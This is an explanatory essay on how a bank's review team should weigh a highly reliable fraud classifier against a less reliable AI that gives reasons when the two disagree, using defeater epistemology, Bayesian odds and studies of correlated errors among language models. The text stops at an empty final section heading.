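# Which AI to trust when a highly reliable system and a less reliable one that gives reasons disagree

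## Two AI systems, one question, opposite answers

When two artificial intelligence (AI) systems give opposite answers to the same question, their user has to decide which to believe. The choice seems easy if one system has a much better record, but it is harder if only the less reliable system gives reasons. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, has a long literature on the related question of when to defer to an authority whose reasoning one cannot follow. Probability theory is also relevant because it provides a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

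A bank runs two AI systems on its outgoing payments. The first, the *classifier*, is right in 99% of cases and gives only its answer. The second, the *reason-giving system*, is right in 80% of cases and gives a *narrative* with each answer, an account of why the answer is true. A customer orders a large transfer to an account she has never paid before. The classifier labels the payment fraud. The reason-giving system labels it legitimate. According to its narrative, the money is the deposit on a house, and a named notary can confirm the sale. The bank's review team has to decide whether the payment is fraudulent.

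A payment is either fraudulent or it isn't, so exactly one of the two systems is right. (With three or more possible answers, both could be wrong.) Nobody has called the notary yet, so the team has only a label from a system that is nearly always right and an explanation from a system that is wrong one time in five.

### What "99% reliable" means

A system's reliability is the fraction of its answers that are right over some stated class of cases. The bank might have arrived at 99% for the classifier by taking 10,000 past payments whose true status it later established and counting 9,900 correct labels. The figure applies to those 10,000 payments and, by extension, to payments like them, but it doesn't show whether the label on this payment is correct.

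If the team knew nothing that set this payment apart from the tested ones, it could reasonably be 99% confident in the label. But it knows that the payment is large, the payee is new, the label was "fraud" rather than "legitimate", and a second system disagrees. Each of these facts picks out a narrower class of cases, in which the classifier's accuracy may be higher or lower than 99%. The team wants to know the classifier's *local reliability*, which is its accuracy on cases that resemble the one at hand.

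### Two ways to lose a reason

A 99% record gives the team a good but defeasible reason to believe "fraud". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a defeasible argument as rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief.

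Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In his example, which develops an idea of Roderick Chisholm's, an observer sees an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This is no evidence that the object is some other color, since a red object would look red under those lights too, but the observer no longer has that reason to think it is red.

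Both kinds of defeater can arise in the payment case. Suppose the team finds the notary's number in a public register, calls, and is told that the sale is real and the account is correct. That is a rebutting defeater for "fraud", because it is evidence that the payment is legitimate. Now suppose the team instead discovers that the classifier received the wrong country code for the receiving bank. That is an undercutting defeater, because it makes the label much less reliable without being evidence that the payment is legitimate. The team is left with whatever it had reason to believe before the classifier answered, which may not be that the payment is legitimate.

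Defeat comes in degrees, and defeaters can themselves be defeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a well-known case in which a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then testifies that he was out of the country and that his identical twin was at the library. Her testimony would cast doubt on the witness's belief until it emerged that she was a compulsive liar and that Tom had no twin. A "notary" who turned out to be working with the thieves would be in the same position as the mother.

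Even without its narrative, the reason-giving system's answer is a rebutting defeater, because it is some evidence that the payment is legitimate. Pollock describes two equally reliable friends, one of whom reports rain while the other reports a fine sunny day. He argues that, with nothing else to go on, one should believe neither. The bank's two systems are far from equally reliable, so that conclusion doesn't apply to them. The team needs a way to quantify the difference in reliability, and the vocabulary of defeaters doesn't provide one.

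### Bayes' rule in odds form

The numbers come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of one answer against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. Odds of 4 to 1 for fraud mean a probability of 4/5. In general, a probability *p* gives odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and odds of *q* give a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*). Evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

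odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the first answer is true than if the second is. A ratio above 1 favours the first answer, and a ratio below 1 favours the second. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however vivid it is. The *prior odds* are the odds before considering either system's output, and for a bank they depend mostly on how common fraud is.

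Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through a medical screening test in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who don't. The disease affects 0.5% of the population, so the prior odds of having it are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199. A positive result is 0.99/0.02 = 49.5 times as likely in a person with the disease as in a person without it. Multiplying the prior odds by 49.5 gives 49.5 to 199, or roughly 1 to 4, so a person with a positive result has about a 20% chance of having the disease.

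This is less surprising when we count people. Of 100,000 people, 500 are sick, and 495 of them test positive. The other 99,500 are healthy, but 2% of them, or 1,990 people, also test positive. So of the 2,485 people who test positive, 495 are sick.

The 99% in that example is the rate among sick people only. Among everyone tested, the test is right about 98% of the time, similar to the bank classifier's 99%. Yet four out of five of its positive results are wrong, while only about one in 20,000 of its negative results is. A single accuracy figure can average over two kinds of answer that differ greatly in reliability. Fraud is rare too, so a classifier could be right about 99% of all payments but a much smaller share of the ones it flags. We can't tell from the 99% figure whether the bank's classifier is like this; we would need to look at its test data.

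The positive result was still strong evidence. It raised the odds from 1 in 199 to about 1 in 4, which is low because the starting odds were so low.

The likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the evidence is conditionally independent. Orloff and Bloom give the example of Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disease. Certain eye problems are ten times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't, and an unusual ability to wrap one hand around the other wrist is nine times as likely. Together the two signs multiply the odds of having the syndrome by 90, provided that they are independent among people with the syndrome and among people without it. If the signs tended to occur together for some other reason, 90 would be the wrong number. The same caution applies to two AI systems that read the same transaction record, since whatever misleads one may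 well mislead the other.

### Follow the record, or follow the reasons

One natural reaction to the disputed payment is to always go with the system that has the better record. The track records alone favour the classifier by 24.75 to 1, if the systems' errors are independent and both records hold for this case. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) gives the philosophical argument for this reaction, which he traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority reliably outperforms you, the best way to reach a true belief is to adopt its verdict, and anything less, such as weighing your own evidence against that verdict, risks making you less accurate. Bjerring and Busch argue similarly that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

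The argument is strong in the bank's case. A team that overrode the classifier whenever it heard a persuasive explanation would make more errors than a team that never did, unless it tended to be persuaded when the classifier was wrong. In the strictest version, the preemption view, the authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons altogether. Lange instead treats deference as a default that can lapse, for instance when the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

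The opposite reaction is to trust the system that gives reasons. A system that is right 99% of the time is still wrong in 1% of cases, and a bare label doesn't show whether this is one of them. Lange notes that AI authorities lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert has weak grounds for a judgment. The other system's narrative gives the team someone to call, and if it is false, they have a fair chance of finding out which part is wrong.

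Both reactions are common among people who have thought about the question at length. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, whose 36 members each spent five days on it. The jurors chose among a system that gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, one in the middle, and one that beat the experts but explained nothing. For diagnosing strokes, 86% chose the most accurate system, and for matching donor kidneys, 92% did. One comment on the kidneys was "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, 25% chose the most accurate system, and for criminal justice 22% did, while the largest group in criminal justice, 42%, preferred the least accurate one. Jurors who wanted explanations gave reasons beyond accuracy, such as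 helping people improve their prospects, but they also expected explanations to make bias easier to find.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated it more than moderately important that an AI be explainable, even when it was 90% accurate. When they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they preferred accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. In *Position* (2026), Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues asked 150 people about AI systems of equal accuracy. Some 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer one that reasons like a thoughtful person and accurately reports how it reached its answer. The bank's systems are not equally accurate, since one makes twenty times as many errors as the other. Keswani and colleagues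 acknowledge that dramatically greater accuracy could be reason enough to prefer a tool.

These studies measure which system people prefer, which is no evidence about whether a payment is legitimate. The participants also valued a different kind of explanation, an account of how the AI had reached its output, whereas the narrative about the house deposit is an account of the payment. That narrative could be useful to the bank even if it had nothing to do with the computation that produced the label "legitimate", as long as the notary exists and confirms the sale. It could also be false even if it accurately reported that computation.

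Feeling convinced by a narrative is not a good measure of its worth either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind for participants with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right.

### Believing and acting

What to believe about the payment and what to do with it are separate questions. Pollock illustrates the distinction with two tied choices. If the considerations for two picnic sites balance exactly, choosing at random is fine, because either site is better than no picnic. If the evidence for two diseases balances exactly, and treating the wrong one would do grave harm, the doctor should hold off. The ignorance is the same in both cases, but a mistake would do far more harm in the second. He adds that a one-dollar lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion dollars is worth buying,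 even though it will almost certainly lose.

So the team may think fraud is very likely and still call the notary before blocking the transfer, because the customer could lose the house if the deposit is blocked. Or it may think fraud is unlikely and still hold the money for an hour, because the bank might never recover it from a thief. The team can make either decision without overstating its confidence, but it needs to estimate the probability of fraud first so that it can weigh the possible losses by how likely they are.

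That gives the order in which the team can work:

1. Compute the odds that the classifier is right from the two track records and the bare fact that the systems disagree.
2. Check whether the 99% holds for payments like this one.
3. Estimate how much likelier the narrative would be if the payment were honest than if it were fraudulent.
4. Find out whether the classifier had already taken the facts in the narrative into account, so as not to count them twice.
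5. Look for conclusive evidence, meaning evidence that would almost never turn up if the answer it supports were false, and work out what it does to the odds.
6. Compare the result with how often people gain by overriding a more reliable system.
7. Block the payment, release it, or hold it while someone makes the call.

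## The odds when only the two track records are known

Suppose the review team knows only the two track records and that the systems disagree. It hasn't read the narrative and doesn't know how common fraud is, so it starts from even prior odds. It also assumes for now that the systems' errors are independent, meaning the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on payments the other system gets wrong than on any others.

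With only two possible answers, the systems disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the classifier is right is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the probability that only the reason-giving system is right is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The *starting odds* that the classifier is right are therefore 0.198 to 0.008, or 24.75 to 1, which is a probability of 96.1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. If each system is equally reliable on fraudulent and legitimate payments, the classifier is 99 times as likely to output "fraud" for a fraudulent payment as for a legitimate one. The other system is four times as likely to output "legitimate" for a legitimate payment as for a fraudulent one (0.80 against 0.20). The team starts with even odds of fraud, multiplies by 99 and divides by 4.

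Here is what the two records imply for 10,000 cases:

| | Reason-giving system right | Reason-giving system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 7,920 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Classifier wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The systems disagree on 2,060 cases, and the classifier is wrong in 80 of them. Disagreement alone therefore raises the classifier's chance of error from 1% to 3.9%. The chance stays low because the weaker system makes so many mistakes that most disagreements are its errors.

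The second system is still worth running. It disagrees with the classifier on 80 of the classifier's 100 errors, and in the 7,940 cases where the two agree, the classifier is wrong in only 20, or 0.25%.

### If the errors are not independent

The two systems may well not be independent, since both read the same transaction record. But their reliabilities alone limit how much this can affect the odds.

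Let *k* be the number of cases, out of 10,000, in which both systems are wrong. The classifier makes only 100 errors, so *k* lies between 0 and 100. The classifier alone is wrong in 100 − *k* cases and the reason-giving system alone in 2,000 − *k*, which makes 2,100 − 2*k* disagreements. The classifier's error rate among disagreements is then

(100 − *k*) / (2,100 − 2*k*)

Each extra shared error subtracts one from the numerator and two from the denominator, which makes the fraction smaller because it is below one half. The fraction is largest when the systems share no errors, at 100/2,100 = 4.8%, and smallest when the reason-giving system repeats all the classifier's errors, at 0/1,900 = 0%. If the errors are independent, *k* = 20 and the fraction is the 3.9% above, which is near the top of the range.

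Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same limits, known as Fréchet bounds, to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. They also give a formula that connects shared errors to correlation. If two systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

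*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For the bank's error rates of 0.01 and 0.20, this comes to 0.002 + 0.0398*ρ*. Since the total can't exceed 0.01, the correlation can't exceed about 0.20. The correlations of 0.4 or more reported between AI models come from models with more similar error rates, so they can't apply here. At a correlation of 0.10, the two systems share about 60 errors. That leaves 40 classifier errors among 1,980 disagreements, so the classifier is wrong in 2.0% of disagreements and the odds in its favour are about 48 to 1.

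So if the systems tend to fail together, the team has less reason to doubt the classifier when they disagree and more reason to doubt it when they agree, because shared errors show up as agreements. With 60 shared errors, the classifier is wrong in 0.75% of agreements, three times the rate if the systems' errors were independent.

The 4.8% ceiling applies to disagreements as a whole, so it may not hold for a particular kind. The team knows which kind it has, because the classifier's label is "fraud" and the other system's is "legitimate".

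### If fraud is rare

Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and each system has the same error rate on fraudulent payments as on legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the classifier flags 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments, which is 9,990. So only 990 of its 10,980 fraud labels, or 9.0%, are correct.

The reason-giving system wrongly clears 20% of the 990 frauds, or 198, and correctly clears 80% of the 9,990 false alarms, or 7,992. Of the 8,190 payments that the classifier flags and the other system clears, 198, or 2.4%, are fraudulent.

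This figure and the 96.1% are both correct. The two systems disagree on 206,000 of the million payments, and the classifier is right on 198,000 of those, or 96.1%. In 197,810 of the disagreements, the classifier labels the payment "legitimate", and it is wrong on only 8 of them. Nearly all of its errors are among the other 8,190 payments, which it flags and the other system clears. The house deposit is one of these.

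In odds form, the team multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 24.75. The result would favour fraud only if more than about 3.9% of payments of this sort (1 in 25.75) were fraudulent. Actual fraud rates are generally much lower. The European Banking Authority (2025), in *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, put fraud at around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024. The share of the number of payments could be quite different, but if it were the same, 1 payment in 50,000 would be fraudulent, and a disputed fraud label would be right about 1 time in 2,000.

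Dividing the classifier's errors differently between fraudulent and legitimate payments would raise the share of its fraud labels that are correct only slightly. At 99% accuracy it makes 10,000 errors per million payments. If it caught all 1,000 frauds, all 10,000 errors would be false alarms, and 1,000 of its 11,000 fraud labels would be correct, or 9.1%. Any other split gives a lower figure. So if most of a bank's fraud labels are correct, either its classifier is right on far more than 99% of all payments, or the 99% comes from a different mix of cases, such as payments an earlier filter had already flagged as suspicious.

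The 2.4% also depends on independence much more than the 96.1% did. If the reason-giving system cleared all 9,990 false alarms, and as few of the flagged frauds as its error rate allows (190), the figure would be 1.9%. If it instead repeated all of the classifier's false alarms, every flagged payment it cleared would be fraudulent, and the figure would be 100%. Real pairs of systems are unlikely to be that extreme, but a bank with labelled past cases shouldn't assume independence, because it can count how many of the payments that the classifier flagged and the other system cleared turned out to be fraudulent.

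The relevant base rate is also the one for large payments to new payees, like this one. Fraud may be much more common among these than among all payments, and the classifier's reliability may also differ for them. The calculations below return to even prior odds to isolate the effect of the systems' answers.

### How many dissenters outweigh the classifier

Suppose the bank runs several 80% systems and all of them disagree with the classifier. If their errors are independent of the classifier's and of one another's, each one divides the odds in the classifier's favor by 4.

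| Independent 80% systems dissenting | Odds that the classifier is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75 to 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 6.19 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 1.55 to 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.39 to 1 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.10 to 1 | 9% |

The classifier is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong when there are three dissenters, but a fourth makes it more likely to be wrong. A simple majority vote would overrule it with only two dissenters, when it is still 86% likely to be right.

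*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, when the accuracies are known, the best way to combine such votes is to weight each one by a function of the system's accuracy. With two possible answers, the weight is the natural logarithm of accuracy/(1 − accuracy). The classifier's weight is 4.60 and an 80% system's is 1.39, so the classifier's vote counts as much as about 3.3 votes from 80% systems.

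Systems of equal accuracy on opposite sides cancel out. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the margin of the vote is itself evidence. In their example, if fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is 84.5% likely to be right. Two such advisers who agreed would be just as likely to be right. In the bank's case, if four systems dissent and one 80% system sides with the classifier, the effect is the same as having three dissenters, and the classifier is 61% likely to be right.

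### Why copies of one model do not count as several

The easiest way to get four dissenters is to run the reason-giving system four times, but the table doesn't apply to them because the runs' errors are far from independent. Four answers of "legitimate" can still look like four opinions, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and the runs may differ.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of yes/no task, including fact-checking and code review. They estimated latent correlations, meaning correlations between the hidden scores that a statistical model assumes lie behind the votes. These tend to be higher than correlations between the errors themselves. For repeated runs of one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a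 majority vote over three runs had almost no benefit.

The same thing happens with medical questions. Wang, Wang and Yang drew eight answers at a time from a small open model in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026). All eight agreed immediately on 59% of the questions in one benchmark, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. If eight independent systems, each right 80% of the time, answered yes/no questions, only about 1 in 65,000 of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

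A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed experiments in which models answered each question 50 times. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but no more accurate.

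If rerunning the model always gives the same answer, ten runs provide no more evidence than one, and the odds stay at 24.75 to 1. Reruns that sometimes differ give the team some information about how stable the answer is, but much less than separate systems would.

### How similar the errors of different models are

Using models from different companies helps, but only partly, because their errors are still correlated. In Li and Hai's data, open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. Under the simplest version of their model, if an unlimited number of systems were each right 80% of the time and had that correlation, their majority verdict would still be wrong about 14% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. So if the team learned only that the majority of such a panel disagreed with the classifier, the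 classifier would still be about 94% likely to be right, provided its errors were independent of the panel's.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ* are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges, or *effective votes*. The nine models are worth about 2.2 effective votes, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 2.6, however large. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

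In the bank's problem, a correlation of 0.39 between two 80% systems means that both are right in 70.2% of cases and both are wrong in 10.2%. Their joint dissent therefore divides the odds that the classifier is right by 6.9, instead of by 16 as it would if they were independent. That leaves the classifier 93% likely to be right, compared with 86% under independence. For four dissenters, the effective-votes formula gives 1.8 votes, which leaves the classifier about 89% likely to be right, compared with 28% if all four were independent. This estimate is rough because the formula measures how much averaging reduces noise, which isn't quite the same as how much joint dissent should change the odds.

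Other measurements vary with the task and the choice of models, but none shows errors that are close to independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 in a pool of fifteen models, and only slightly lower values for models from different providers. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of that correlation probably comes from the questions, since an outcome nobody could have foreseen pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

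An average correlation between pairs can also miss cases where every system fails at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers competition mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but shared failures of this kind matter a lot when several systems dissent together.

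*Too good to be true* (2016) analyses the same problem for eyewitnesses at police line-ups. If the line-up has even a small chance of being biased towards the suspect, then beyond a certain number of witnesses, each further identification makes guilt *less* likely. With even prior odds and a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%.

Suppose that something in the records of 1% of the bank's payments leads every 80% system to answer "legitimate" regardless of the truth, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Four dissenters then divide the odds by 36, which leaves the classifier 73% likely to be right. Ten dissenters divide the odds by only 12, which leaves it 90% likely to be right. Ten dissenters are weaker evidence than four because ten independent 80% systems would all give the right answer only about one time in ten. When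 all ten agree, a common cause becomes a serious possibility, and if there is one, their agreement is no evidence about the payment.

Extra models can still help. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked fifteen models for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Combinations that learned from past questions how to weight each model were more accurate than any single model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. So the choice of extra models matters, and a bank can do better than picking one from each company.

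Almost all of these results are about language models, and the bank's classifier might be a different kind of system, trained only on transaction data. Its errors could have little in common with those of the reason-giving system, which would bring the starting odds closer to the figure for independent errors, 24.75 to 1. But it wouldn't make several language models independent of one another, as the table of dissenters requires.

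### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, both systems can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose there are four, all equally likely beforehand, and a system that errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong ones. The odds favoring the classifier's answer over the other system's are still 24.75 to 1, because each system's chance of picking a particular wrong answer is a third of its error rate. But the correct answer may now be one of the other two, so the probability is 95.5% that the classifier is right, 3.9% that the reason-giving system is right, and 0.6% that neither is.

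The bigger change comes when several dissenters give the *same* answer. If errors are spread over three wrong answers, independent systems rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Each dissenter now divides the odds between the two answers by 12 instead of 4 (0.80 divided by 0.20/3), while the classifier's own ratio rises from 99 to 297. The classifier is 67% likely to be right against two dissenters and 15% against three. With a yes/no question, it took four dissenters to bring that likelihood below 50%.

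But models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after accounting for shared providers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

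The overlap was greater still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If all the errors on each question were the same wrong answer, the extra options would make no difference, and each independent dissenter would again divide the odds by 4, as with a yes/no question.

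## Checking whether the 99% holds for this case

The starting odds of 24.75 to 1 depend on the classifier being 99% reliable on payments like the disputed one. It may not be, because a system can average 99% while being nearly perfect on most cases and poor on a few.

### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose 2% of the bank's payments arrive in a new message format, which came into use after the bank trained the classifier. The classifier is right on 99.8% of payments in the old format but only 60% of those in the new one. Its average is 0.98 × 0.998 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.990, so its track record still shows 99%. The reason-giving system is right 80% of the time in both formats, and the two systems' errors are independent within each format. Here is what happens over 10,000 payments:

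| | Old format | New format | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Classifier wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Systems disagree | 1,972 | 88 | 2,060 |
| Systems disagree and classifier wrong | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Classifier's chance of being right in a disagreement | 99.2% | 27% | 96% |

The last column matches the earlier calculation from the track records alone, so the team could not detect a problem from the overall figures. But 64 of the 80 disagreements in which the classifier is wrong come from the new format. Within that format, the odds that the classifier is right are 0.60 × 0.20 to 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.375 to 1.

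The team may only suspect that the payment is in the new format. Its suspicion then determines how much to trust the classifier:

| Probability of the new format, before considering the disagreement | Probability that the classifier is right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 27% |

If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the payment is in the new format, the two systems are almost exactly equally likely to be right. The systems disagree on 44% of payments in the new format and only 20% of those in the old one, so their disagreement raises the probability of the new format from 50% to 69%. If the team's 50% estimate already took the disagreement into account, the probability that the more reliable system is right would be 63%, halfway between 99% and 27%.

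The new format may also make the reason-giving system less reliable. If its reliability on that format also fell to 60%, the two systems would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. If it fell to 50%, its answer would be no better than a guess, and the classifier would be 60% likely to be right. So the team can't trust the reason-giving system over the classifier just because a payment is unusual.

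Real systems have weak spots like this. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% when they grouped the images by recorded facts such as age, sex and camera position. It ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that a clustering algorithm formed using the model's predictions and the images' visual features.

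In the worst group, the model labelled 98% of the enlarged hearts positive, but also 98% of the others, so a positive label there was no evidence of an enlarged heart. This happened partly because the images were grouped by the model's own predictions. But some of the other differences between groups were real and unexplained. For example, two groups of side-view images with similar recorded characteristics differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points. A bank's system might likewise be less accurate for a group of cases that no column in the bank's database identifies.

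### Defeat in terms of probability

Learning that a payment is in the new format is an undercutting defeater, because it makes the fraud label less informative. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes the philosopher Kotzen's probabilistic definitions of both kinds of defeat. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the payment is fraudulent, *E* the classifier's label, *D* the new information and *K* everything else the team knows.

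*D* is an *opposing* defeater, Kotzen's term for a rebutting one, if both of these hold:

p(*H* | *E* and *D*) < p(*H* | *E*)

p(*H* | *D*) < p(*H*)

In words, *D* makes fraud less likely whether or not we know the label, as a notary's confirmation does.

*D* is an *undercutting* defeater if it lowers the degree to which *E* confirms *H*. Kotzen's preferred measure of that degree is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

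log [ p(*E* | *H* and *K*) / p(*E* | not-*H* and *K*) ]

The new format lowers the label's likelihood ratio from 99 to 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. With even prior odds, the label alone would then make fraud 60% likely instead of 99%. If honest and fraudulent payments use the new format equally often, the format is a purely undercutting defeater. If the format is mainly for property purchases and thieves rarely use it, its use is also evidence against fraud. It then both undercuts and rebuts, which Kotzen calls a hybrid.

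One objection to these definitions is that probabilities leave out causes. Suppose the team learns that the classifier read the wrong country code, which makes its label worthless. Suppose a different classifier only applies a threshold to another firm's risk score. The team looks up the score and finds it just above the threshold, at a value equally common among fraudulent and honest payments. In both cases the label's likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the discovery is no evidence of whether the payment is fraudulent, so the probabilities are identical even though the causes differ.

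But only the classifier with the wrong code malfunctioned. The other one worked as intended, and its label became redundant once the team saw the score behind it. Some philosophers treat this as a separate kind of defeat, called *screening off*, and define it in causal terms. The distinction matters in practice because the team can correct a country code and rerun the classifier, but after a borderline score it needs information that the score left out. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a longer list by Dutant and Littlejohn, with eight kinds of defeater.

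### Where errors come from and what reveals them

Engineers often list the ways a machine could fail before they build it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest doing the same for algorithms, so that a user sees a defeater when there is one. They distinguish five sources of error:

1. *General inaccuracy.* Algorithms make some mistakes even on familiar inputs. If a classifier labels a video "cat" and a map of the most influential pixels highlights the grass, the map undercuts the label. A separate system that detects barking rebuts it.
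2. *Covariate shift.* The inputs no longer resemble the training data. A warning that the input is an outlier is an undercutting defeater. Knowledge of what has changed can be a rebutting one. For example, a new programme for job seekers with a certain skill is a reason to think they are more employable than an older model predicts.
3. *Missing features.* A model that knows only about school degrees will miss a job seeker's self-taught coding skills. The person affected often has the missing fact, so they should have a way to submit it.
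4. *Bias.* The user can test whether the output changes when only a protected characteristic, such as nationality, is different. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count a change as a rebutting defeater. By Kotzen's definitions it looks more like an undercutting one, since an applicant whose nationality triggered a fraud flag could still be a fraudster.
5. *Spurious correlations.* The algorithm depends on a pattern with no causal basis, as in a system that claimed to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. The authors know of no readily available tool that detects this, so designers have to consult the scientific literature.

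The disputed payment could involve several of these. A new format would be covariate shift, and the house sale could be a missing feature if the classifier sees only transaction data.

Two military cases show how important it is that defeaters reach the person deciding. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles at its highest level of certainty. The officer Stanislav Petrov had about 25 minutes before a missile might strike. After five minutes, he decided that it was probably a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would launch a first strike with only five missiles, which was a rebutting defeater, and he distrusted the system, which was an undercutting one. Ground radar had detected nothing, but this was not yet evidence of a false alarm, because radar wouldn't have detected a real attack in the first few minutes either. The alarm was later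 found to have been caused by sunlight reflected off clouds.

In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's system had at first correctly identified the plane as civilian. The operator then forgot to reset the system's range, and it picked up a military aircraft on the ground at an Iranian base. A warning about the range would have undercut the "military" identification. The crew also had rebutting evidence that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but this was on a screen far from the one showing the flight path. A log of commercial flights was available too, but the area's four time zones confused the operator who checked it, and the ship's sharp turns scattered the documents.

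The Dutch tax agency's failure is much closer to the bank's situation. The agency used an algorithm to flag benefit applications as possibly fraudulent, and managers deliberately showed officials only whether an application was suspicious. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that officials could have checked whether an applicant had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for several years, since the known fraudsters had used fake addresses. But they add that the fraudsters might change their methods. That would make both the algorithm and these checks less reliable. Similarly, if thieves have recently learned to pass off their transfers as house deposits, a good record on last year's payments is a poor guide to how reliable either of the bank's systems is now.

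### How narrow the comparison should be

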